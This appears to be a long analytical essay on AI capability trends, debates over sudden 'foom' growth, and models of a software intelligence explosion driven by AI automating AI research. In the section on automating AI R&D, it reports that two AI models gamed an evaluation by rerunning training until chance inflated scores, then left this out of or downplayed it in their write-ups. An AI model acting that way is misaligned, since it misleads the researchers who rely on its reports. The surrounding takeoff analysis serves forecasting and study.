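A trend can bend on one scale and not on another. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have time horizons of 3, 30 and 300 minutes. METR's method, with the slope used earlier (β = 0.86), gives these results:

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | 3 | 30 | 300 | Acceleration |
| Doublings since the first model | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 | Steady progress |
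| Success rate on 3-minute tasks | 50% | 88% | 98% | Slowdown |

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so even a steadily doubling time horizon may hide an acceleration in ability. On METR's enlarged suite, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than five hours. The horizon doubled about every 174 days between the first two models, mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, and about every 113 days between the last two, entirely above that range. The acceleration would therefore look even larger if measured by difficulty.

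Sharp breaks do not depend on the scale in this way. Converting OpenAI's loss to perplexity, for example, multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so their ratio at that point is still 7.1. No smooth change of scale could remove the break in loss or create one in the ECI on the same date, so the choice of scale does not explain why the two measures differ in early 2026.

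Comparisons in calendar time survive any change of scale that keeps the models in order. Epoch AI's data show how long Anthropic took to reach roughly the same scores as OpenAI:

| ECI score, approximately | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | o1, December 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 69 days |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 109 days |
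| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 56 days |
| 162 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 47 days |

Anthropic fell further behind during 2025 and then caught up, scoring 174 in November 2026, about a week before OpenAI roughly matched it. This supports nostalgebraist's claim that Anthropic sped up relative to OpenAI in late 2025, regardless of how the index spaces its scores. But the individual delays are imprecise, because a two-point error in a score corresponds to about seven weeks at the frontier's usual pace.

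## The argument from short descriptions to sudden growth

Some researchers expect AI capability to rise far more suddenly than any of these trends suggest. One of their arguments starts from the size of the human genome:

1. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. At two bits per base, it holds about 775 MB.
2. Only part of the genome concerns the brain.
3. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, but the genetic differences between the two species are much smaller than the whole genome.
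4. The design of general intelligence is therefore short.
5. Researchers may need only a few more insights to complete such a design.
6. Once they have it, AI capability could jump without a matching rise in training compute.

Steps 1 to 4 concern the length of a design, step 5 concerns how hard it is to find, and step 6 concerns the compute needed to use it.

### Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's versions

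In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and the transcript of a second debate, held in person in 2011.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued mainly from human evolution. He guessed that in our ancestors one mental improvement had led to another: modeling other minds helped them model their own, which led to language, then politics, then stronger selection for wit. The improvements came close together even though natural selection did not speed up.

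In 2011, Yudkowsky put the size of the human genome at 750 MB and said at least 90% of it was junk, which leaves less than 75 MB to specify the whole body. He also guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights to understand intelligence, but presented this as an intuition from reading the field, not a calculation.

He also cited a rough limit on the speed of evolution of one bit per generation. If only two of a couple's 16 children reproduce, selection has cut the number by a factor of eight, which is three bits. At one bit per generation and 20 years per generation, the five million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees allow 250,000 bits, or 31 kB, less than a third of the size of the example model's training script. Yudkowsky noted that another calculation allows faster evolution.

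Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds that the gains did not become steadily harder to get. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" but reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer analysis.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) relies more on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and guesses that someone will find it in 5 to 25 years.

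Byrnes predicts that training a human-level system from scratch with the new method would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. If GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is the reference, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $28,000 to $56,000 at the rental prices used earlier. Byrnes also predicts that going from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. This would not require the AI to improve itself, because the new method would already be powerful enough.

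### What the genome's size shows

The genome should be compared with a training script rather than a trained model, because it specifies how a brain grows and learns, not what an adult knows. The example model's weights take up 140 GB, about 180 times as much as the genome, while its training script takes up 100 kB. By this comparison, current AI already has a shorter design than the brain, but the example model still needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

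The 775 MB figure also depends on what reads the genome. A cell supplies chemistry that a computer lacks, and a program that had to imitate that chemistry might be much longer. Engineers do not need to imitate it if they can find the learning method itself. The genome's size is therefore decent evidence that the brain's learning method is not enormously complicated, but it does not limit how many lines of code the method would take.

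The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky observed in the 2011 debate that chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as ours, but some of ours are larger. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. A small genetic change could make a brain grow larger, just as adding one zero to the number of steps in a training script multiplies the compute by ten. Some of the difference between the species may therefore come from more compute, with no new insight.

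On the other hand, a threefold increase is small by AI standards, and tripling a language model's training compute does not turn it into a different kind of system. If tripling brain size had such a large effect, then either other changes in the design mattered or ability rises steeply at some point. Yudkowsky compared such a steep rise to dialing a phone number, since a caller who gets 90% of the digits right still does not reach the person.

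Hanson's alternative explanation was that humans acquired language and could pass on what they learned, so each generation started with more knowledge than the last. He also thought that chimpanzees could do many more jobs if they were willing to follow instructions. Yudkowsky replied with the case of Kanzi, an ape who picked up surprising abilities among humans but did not become a scientist. Kanzi's limits suggest that culture alone cannot close the gap between apes and humans, but they do not show how much of human ability would remain without culture.

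### Searching for a short program

Even if a short program for general intelligence exists, finding it may be very hard. *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (Häggström, 2015) discusses this objection, which the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt makes in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Husfeldt imagines a library of every possible program up to an enormous length. He accepts that it contains a superintelligent program, but argues that nobody could find it by checking the programs one by one. There are about 10^241 possible files of just 100 bytes, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

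Husfeldt acknowledges that evolution found the human brain by improving simpler brains step by step, without checking every possibility. He doubts whether people can recognize and follow such a path. He adds that for many computational problems, nobody knows a better method than exhaustive search. He also thought machine learning was an unlikely route to superintelligence.

Häggström, a mathematician, answers that the library must have a lot of structure, since otherwise nobody could write useful programs. Evolution's success suggests that the region containing intelligent programs has structure too, and engineers can use their intelligence to make "clever macro-moves" that evolution cannot. Machine learning has since produced models that prove major theorems, so Häggström's optimism about the search has held up better than Husfeldt's doubts.

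The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy, in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, tries to make the difficulty more precise. The problem is to find a program that scores as high as possible on a measure of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's. Kosoy conjectures that the compute needed to solve it grows exponentially with the length of the program. One motivation is an idealized method of prediction that tries every program up to T bits long for T steps each, which takes on the order of

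T × 2^T steps.

For T = 100, this is about 10^32 steps, 100,000 times the 10^27 FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps.

This is a conjecture supported by analogies. A commenter objected that developers only need a program that works, not the shortest or best one. The commenter also pointed out that a long description alone does not make an object hard to produce, since random strings have the longest descriptions and are trivial to generate. Kosoy granted that human-level AI could be feasible even if the general problem is exponential.

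If the search is so hard, evolution's success needs explaining. Kosoy attributes it to luck, arguing that intelligence evolves somewhere in an infinite universe, however unlikely it is, and that only the places where it evolves have anyone to wonder about it. This could explain one success on Earth, but not why engineers keep finding better learning systems, because nobody's existence depends on their success. Structure in the space of programs explains both evolution's success and the engineers' repeated success.

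### The compute behind the genome

A genome is short, but it is the result of a very long search. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation that search took. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that the average one had the brain of a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second, and that this continued for about a billion years, rounded to 10^16 seconds:

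10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

This is 10^14 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, which is doubtful, it would take another 20 years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

Even with 10^41 operations, a blind search could cover only very short programs. If testing a program took a single operation, that would be just enough to test every program of about 136 bits, or 17 bytes. Evolution must have been much more efficient than blind search, or as lucky as Kosoy suggests.

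Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call Cotra's figure a soft upper bound on what engineers should need. It assumes that their methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. Sempere objects that the figure counts only the animals' brains. Anyone who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the world in which the animals lived. Ahuja and Schmidt collected this and other criticisms, some of which come with estimates of their own:

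| Basis of the estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Activity of animals' neurons (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| The same, corrected for the possibility that evolution was lucky | Up to 10^47 |
| Solar energy reaching Earth, converted at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 |
| Solar energy, converted at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10^45 |
| Simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10^60 |

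Ahuja and Schmidt prefer 2 × 10^40. They spent about 15 hours trying to work out how crude a simulated world could be and still produce intelligence, but made little progress. That is probably the most important unknown, since simulating every molecule would be unnecessary if a simple game world were enough.

The strongest reply is that engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2008 with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Each step helps them survive, but they never evolve general addition because the special cases already cover most of their needs. A person who understands addition can solve all the cases at once.

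Evolution selected animals for leaving offspring, which depends on intelligence but also on teeth, immune systems and much else. Most of the computation in Cotra's total took place in creatures with almost no brain. Some of that computation may have been needed before intelligence could evolve, but nobody knows how much.

According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate over Cotra's report, Yudkowsky thinks the right comparison for AI training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Under the middle estimate used earlier, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by age 13. The two ends of Yudkowsky's range therefore differ by a factor of more than 10^17. The amount of compute evolution used does not prove that finding a good design takes a lot of compute, or support a forecast that it will take little.

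### Architecture and content

A genome can produce a scientist only with a womb, a body, years of learning and a culture's accumulated knowledge. Hanson made this his main objection to Yudkowsky, and described their disagreement as one between architecture (the basic structure of a mind) and content (everything the mind has learned).

Hanson compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better-designed roads, subways and pipes, but few people would move there, because most of New York's value is in what it already contains. Similarly, a group of people with slightly better brains, left alone in a forest, would lose to a modern society with its accumulated knowledge. A new AI in a basement would have to compete with the whole world while starting with almost nothing.

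Hanson also doubted that a few insights are ever enough. Douglas Engelbart's team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team still did not become radically more productive than others. Hanson thought this was because useful tools also depend on thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of users and builders.

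Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate content, but lack the architecture to do it well. He argued that once an AI had the right architecture, it could take much of human knowledge from the internet instead of rediscovering everything on its own.

Both sides drew on the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the early 1980s, Lenat's program Eurisko improved its own rules for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it contained too little knowledge and started Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand. Hanson agreed with Lenat. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had been collecting knowledge for years without a sudden growth in capability.

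Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson was right that a capable system needs a vast amount of content. The example model trained on 60 TB of text, most of it a record of what people had already worked out. Yudkowsky was right that a machine with a general learning method could absorb this content from the internet in months. Cyc, which relied on hand-written rules, never came close to doing this.

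Byrnes accepts that a new AI would have to learn a lot, but thinks it would learn differently from a language model. Byrnes's example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created although nobody around them used a grammatical sign language. A language model trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammar. The children's invention is good evidence that people have powerful ways of learning. But a language arises among people who communicate with each other, so the example also fits Hanson's view that much of human ability comes from groups.

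### What the history of language models supports

The core algorithms of language models are simple. A commenter on Byrnes's post observes that attention, backpropagation and gradient descent (the rule for adjusting parameters) can each be described in a paragraph or a page. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists about half a dozen landmark discoveries that led to current models, from the first neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning and the transformer to long chains of reasoning in 2024. That number is close to Yudkowsky's guess of ten, although there is no standard way to count insights.

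The same history is evidence against the final step of the argument. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, and the Astral Codex Ten article attributes most of that time to scaling up. The training run in the original transformer paper used roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP. If the figure of 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra is right, training compute has since grown by a factor of more than 100 million, while the basic design can still be described in a few pages. The short description was compatible with a very large amount of computation, as the concept of logical depth would suggest.

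Better methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of capability, but the gains were largest when developers also used more compute. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to two changes, which supports the idea that a few insights matter most. But one of those changes, the transformer, had an advantage that grew with training compute, so its inventors could not have obtained the full benefit with little compute.

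Reasoning training came closest to producing a sudden jump, most clearly in competition mathematics, where DeepSeek's R1-Zero made large gains. Across many benchmarks, however, reasoning models roughly doubled the pace of progress, which is a large effect but far smaller than the jump Byrnes expects.

Byrnes can reply that none of this applies, because the argument concerns a method nobody has found. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities early but makes it hard to go much further. A system that learned more like a brain would have to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would seem unimpressive for a long time, but once it reached human level, it would have little trouble surpassing it.

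A commenter on Byrnes's post disputes this, arguing that someone will have a less efficient version of a new method before anyone has the efficient one. Developers will then run the less efficient version on large clusters or combine it with language models. The commenter expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to reach a strongly superhuman level than to reach a skilled human level.

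Byrnes asks what would slow progress at that point, since more neurons, faster chips and extra copies are all easy to add. The commenter answers that the algorithm itself would, because it may start out a thousand times less efficient than the brain and take years to improve. The history of language models supports the commenter, because their methods improved through many rounds of research. But that history covers only one family of methods, and Byrnes argues that much of the improvement came from language models' dependence on data and compute.

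Children's learning, rather than the genome, is the best evidence that much less compute could be enough. Under the middle estimate, a child uses about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by age 13, about 2,500 times less than GPT-6 Astra's reported training compute. If a machine could learn as efficiently, a developer could train it with a tiny fraction of the compute used today. However, the estimate is very uncertain, and children start with learning methods that evolution had already found.

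A jump in capability may not need such an efficient method. Astral Codex Ten points out that the leading companies already own huge numbers of chips. If one of them found a better method in 2030, it could train a very large model immediately, without the years of scaling up that followed the transformer. The compute used for the new method would rise suddenly even if total compute did not. This route to a sudden jump is more plausible than a brain in a basement, because the new method only has to be better than the old one at the scale the companies have already reached.

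No one knows how soon someone will find such a method. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a mathematical problem can stay unsolved for a very long time despite its fame and a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the hypothesis with the help of AI. The example still shows that important ideas can take more than a century to find, but the proof weakens Byrnes's expectation that language models will be only ordinary research tools in the search for a new method.

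## The argument from better software to a feedback loop

Existing AI systems could produce a jump in capability if they could improve their own training methods. A system that does AI research could find ways to get the same performance from less compute. The same chips could then run more copies of the system, which would find further ways to reduce compute. Forecasters call the fastest version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. It needs no new chips, so limits on chip production would not prevent it.

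The newsletter article *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at intellectual work could design still better machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Current systems test a change by experiment instead of proving that it will help, and keep the new version if it scores better. These experiments take compute, and the main dispute is over how much the need for compute limits the feedback loop.

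### Doublings that speed up or slow down

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forecasters express this as a number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years so far, and another 1,000 make its methods four times as efficient. Efficiency has doubled twice, so r is 2. In general,

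efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of AI researchers the chips can run is proportional to efficiency. Each doubling then has twice as many researchers as the last, and it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

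times as long. With r = 2, twice as many researchers face 1.41 times as much work, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. With r = 1, the work and the researchers both double, and every doubling takes the same time. With r = 0.7, there is 2.69 times as much work, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go as follows:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
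|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |

At r = 2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually bend such growth into an S-shape long before that point, but nobody knows when they would take effect in AI research.

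Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses similar assumptions. It holds the compute for experiments constant and makes research labor proportional to the level of software. It also attributes half of recent AI progress to growth in compute and half to better software. If so, freezing the stock of chips would at first halve the pace of progress, and software would have to improve twice as fast as before to make up the loss. A reader of the paper's LessWrong version worried that such a formal model makes crude guesses about its inputs look like evidence. The worry is fair because the result depends heavily on r.

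The model also counts researchers without accounting for how good they are. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change little. Most people who talk about an intelligence explosion have smarter AI in mind, rather than more copies of the same AI. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is equivalent to, and the answer could raise or lower r.

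### What the estimates of r depend on

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, first used the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was so large that the estimates as a whole ranged from below 1 to above it. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which came largely from work in computer vision.

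Their second measure of effort combines OpenAI's compute spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Spending grew 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, which are continuous growth rates of 1.3 and 0.85. They give compute a weight of about two-thirds, its estimated share of research spending. For efficiency they use a rate of 1.1, or threefold a year. These figures give

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

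which is almost exactly at the threshold. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academics would lower the growth rate of effort and so raise r.

The numerator causes more trouble, because published estimates of efficiency growth differ so much. The next table keeps OpenAI's staff and spending figures and changes only the efficiency estimate:

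| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the estimate | r | Each doubling's length relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Small training runs | 0.41 | 2.7 |
| 3-fold | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| 6-fold | Capability scores of frontier models | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| 10-fold | Ho's own guess, including post-training | 2.0 | 0.71 |

A forecaster who trusts the small experiments gets a loop that fades quickly, while one who trusts benchmark scores gets a loop that accelerates.

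For a fixed stock of chips, the lower figures may be more relevant, because some past gains depended on ever larger training runs. In image recognition, OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's method, which does not hold performance fixed, gave a doubling time of nine months. With the same growth in research effort, using the slower rate reduces r by 44%.

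Data raises a similar problem. Ho and Whitfill write that a software intelligence explosion could look less likely if most software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han's experiments give some support to that premise, since better data contributed more than better training recipes. An AI researcher would then have to produce better training data as well as better algorithms, and producing and testing data can take a lot of compute.

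### Whether a lack of experiments would stop the loop

If the number of AI researchers doubles and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the argument.

How serious it is depends on how well labor can replace compute. Researchers with few chips can think harder about which experiments to run, or test ideas on small models. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, and extra labor alone achieves nothing. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labor helps, but only up to a ceiling. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. A standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight is

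research effort = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where K is compute for experiments and L is labor. If K stays fixed, research effort grows by these factors:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 320,000 | None |

Forethought's essay works through the case in the second row, where even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. It also quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both inputs.

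In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace employees with compute should use much more compute per employee. In their first model, a 1% rise in relative wages went with a rise of about 2.6% in research compute per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. If this estimate is right, labor and compute are good substitutes, and the loop could accelerate.

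The second model accounts for the growing size of frontier models. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper during those years, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the models grew so fast. This model gives σ = −0.10. Theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

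Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company and year, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second model therefore holds one of its two inputs, the number of near-frontier experiments, constant. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first model uses better data, but it doesn't account for the large increase since 2014 in the compute needed to test an idea at the frontier.

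The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually holds the loop back. It could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, but in that case human researchers could have started an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, extra labor counts only in proportion to its weight. Ho and Whitfill give labor a weight of one-third, so r has to exceed 3, and all their central estimates of r are lower than that.

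One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Both inputs then double, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, whatever the value of σ. This is convincing for a company that wants to run today's capabilities with less compute. But a company that wants a more capable model would also use the new method in its largest training run. Its experiments would then need stronger models too, so the number of near-frontier experiments would not rise, as Whitfill and Wu note.

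Time is a separate constraint, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The simple model assumes instead that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would like companies or funders to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare the researchers' discoveries. Such a trial would measure the compute bottleneck more directly than a decade of company accounts does.

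### How much AI research AI does now

The simple model assumes that AI can do the whole job of a researcher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of that assumption. Epoch AI gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 chip-hours each and asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. It compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

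Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

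Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper, but they also fell short of its results. These systems therefore still have difficulty carrying out a known idea. The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI can already speed up research without being able to do all of it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. In July the startup Weco announced that an AI agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result beat a version engineers had tuned for two years. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" on schedule. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 considers all such feedback loops partial, because people still set the goals, tests and budgets.

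The amount of code is a poor measure of research. Kwa argues that if a researcher spends half their time coding and the other half on work they can't skip, faster coding can at most double their useful code output. Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in code therefore means either that researchers now use code for problems they once solved in other ways, or that much of the extra code adds little. A commenter describes the second possibility at another workplace, where teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

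Anthropic's estimate is closer to the input required for the feedback model. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speedup. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would require Claude to help a great deal with the work that people still lead.

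METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, which implies such a speedup. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

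### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If compute and software contribute equally to progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on labor and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments do not increase, tripling the pace of software progress takes 3^2 = 9 times as much labor. Cotra allows for other assumptions and gets a range of four to nine.

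Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up research labor about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

This chain of reasoning magnifies any error in the first number. The table repeats the calculation with equal contributions for other values in METR's range, assuming that AI caused the entire acceleration:

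| Speedup of overall progress | Required speedup of software progress | Required speedup of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The weight given to compute also matters. If experiment compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, tripling software progress takes 27 times as much labor. A 12-fold speedup would then raise overall progress by a factor of only 1.6. The staff's self-reports are consistent with METR's central estimate under Cotra's assumptions, but with this weight they would be consistent with a much smaller acceleration.

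### Forecasts

The fastest forecasts extrapolate from Anthropic's acceleration. Cotra calculates that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report similarly but says the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. Both rely on a capability index that covers one company's models and consists largely of tasks with clear answers. If progress on such tasks has outpaced progress on the rest of research, such as choosing what to work on, the extrapolation overestimates the speed of progress.

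OpenAI bases its expectations partly on prediction loss. The company aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 fits this expectation but does not show that a feedback loop has begun, since more chips could also have caused the fall. To estimate r from the loss curve, outsiders would need the training compute of each model. One weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that a computer can check a finished proof with little compute, while testing a new pretraining method may require a large training run.

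Other forecasts start from effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold. They say a feedback loop could raise this rate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add another threefold a year for post-training and arrive at more than 30-fold. The extra factor of three comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic, and over five years it multiplies the projected total by 3^5, or 243. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research labor to grow so much faster than human research labor that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

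Ege Erdil expects slower change. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the automation startup Mechanize, had timelines of 2045 or later. They considered an intelligence explosion implausible, but expected AI eventually to make the economy double every year or two. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a much stricter measure than a benchmark index, because a few tasks that AI cannot do are enough to delay it. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* traces much of Erdil and Besiroglu's disagreement with the AI Futures Project to different intuitions about a quantity that nobody can yet measure.

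Errors in r matter most when r is close to 1, as several of the estimates are. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about three years with r = 1.2 and about 12 years with r = 0.8. With OpenAI's staff and spending figures, an r of 1.2 corresponds to a 4-fold efficiency gain a year, and an r of 0.8 to a 2.5-fold gain. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by far more than that.
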